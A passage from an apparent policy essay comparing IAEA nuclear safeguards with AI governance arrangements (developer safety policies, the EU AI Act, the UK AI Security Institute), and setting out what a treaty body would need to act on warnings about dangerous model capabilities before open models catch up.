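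A later warning can still help other people prepare. Companies that sell sensitive materials could check their customers more carefully, and health agencies could look for the most likely threats. Developers could also use the months before open models catch up to give defenders early access to the stronger closed models. But these steps respond to a danger that has already spread, and the warning would have to reach different people than one meant to stop a release.

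The time available for a response looks short beside the record of existing institutions.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the models going offline | Same day |
| End of SecureBio's tests to the release of GPT-5.5 | 2 weeks |
| Average lag of open models | About 4 months |
| IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 to its report to the Security Council in September 2026 | Almost 15 months |
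| Salisbury attack to the listing of Novichoks taking effect | 27 months |

A body that moved as slowly as the IAEA's Board did after June 2025 would take more than three times as long as open models need to catch up. Even if it moved at the Board's 2005–06 pace, open models could catch up in that time.

### Who can change a threshold and who can enforce it

SAGSI advised on the significant quantities (SQs) and timeliness goals, the IAEA adopted them, and safeguards agreements require states to accept inspections. SAGSI's experts were not fully independent of their governments, but no single government can change an SQ, so a state with too much unexplained plutonium can't solve its problem by raising the SQ.

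An AI developer usually does all of this itself. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, some outside observers thought it had weakened several commitments. Rost notes that no external body could object, demand reasons or impose consequences. When Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A commitment that depends on competitors' progress is likely to lapse just when several companies are approaching a dangerous ability together, though Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company achieves little when others carry on.

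AI thresholds will need updating far more often than the IAEA's quantities, and revising them is not a fault in itself. Rost describes how the US Food and Drug Administration combines flexibility with outside control for medical devices that continue to learn. The agency and the manufacturer agree in advance on which changes the manufacturer may make freely and which require a new review. A treaty body could handle updates to AI models, and to the thresholds themselves, in the same way.

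| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | The IAEA, on SAGSI's advice | IAEA inspectors | The Board reports the state to the Security Council |
| Developers' policies | The developer | The developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | The developer applies its own protections |
| EU AI Act | The law sets the compute threshold; companies set their own risk tiers | The company first, then the Commission if it chooses | Fines, restriction or withdrawal from the market |
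| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody, in law | The institute, if the developer agrees | Advice |

Among current AI arrangements, the European Union's comes closest to a complete process for turning a warning into action. Its AI Act lets an independent scientific panel send the Commission a formal alert about a general-purpose model. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, itself or through outside experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. But these powers apply only to the EU market, and the Commission has had them for only a few months. Withdrawing a model also doesn't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

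Outside evaluators often know the most about a model's risks but have the least power to act on them. OpenAI decided when SecureBio could test its models and what to do about the results. Britain's institute also depends on developers' cooperation. Rost writes that the institute can't compel disclosure, require changes or block a release, and that if a developer refuses to share a model early, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The institute's findings may still persuade a developer that wants its approval, but the developer that most needs persuading may not give it access.

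### What a treaty body would need

The biological and chemical weapons conventions (BWC and CWC) have procedures for raising an alarm, but these start from a suspected breach. Under Article VI of the BWC, a state that finds another in breach can complain to the Security Council. The CWC's challenge inspections also start from a concern about non-compliance. When a company discovers a dangerous ability in its own model, neither the company nor its government has breached either treaty. The parties would need to add a new kind of notice that alleges no breach, and a duty on governments to make their developers send it. The duty would have to begin once a near-final model exists, because a notice sent on the day of release would leave no time to act beforehand.

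Someone would also have to receive the notice. The OPCW has a permanent staff and an Executive Council of member states, so it is clear where a chemical warning would go. The BWC has no comparable organisation. Its proposed scientific review group would report once a year, and at the average lag, open models could catch up three times between reports. Whoever received the notice would have to keep the details secret, because weapon-makers could learn which model to use from a full description of what it can do.

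The response would need a deadline as well. With only two weeks between outside tests and release, as with GPT-5.5, a body could spend one week on expert review and the other asking the government concerned to delay the release. It could not convene all its member states in that time, so they would have to authorise its director in advance to make the request, and review the decision afterwards. Governments could also follow Roberts's advice about agreeing penalties early, by settling beforehand that a model above the threshold stays behind filters, goes only to vetted users, or does not have its weights published until a review is complete.

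The body would depend on governments to carry out its requests. The United States and the European Union have the legal means to restrict a closed model, and most of the leading developers are American. Belfield proposes giving an international agency more leverage by letting only countries that meet its standards import advanced chips. That might persuade a government that wants to build large models to comply, but it would do little about a government that already has its own chip industry or a person running a downloaded model on an ordinary computer.

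Finally, the parties would have to trust the evidence. When foreign intelligence agencies gave the IAEA documents about Iran's weapons research in 2011, a former Iranian nuclear official called the controversy "100 percent political". Roberts thinks such challenges to secret evidence delayed action. A government defending its leading AI company could say the same about test results from a rival country. A treaty body would therefore need its own evaluators, or outside ones whose methods the parties had accepted before the first warning.
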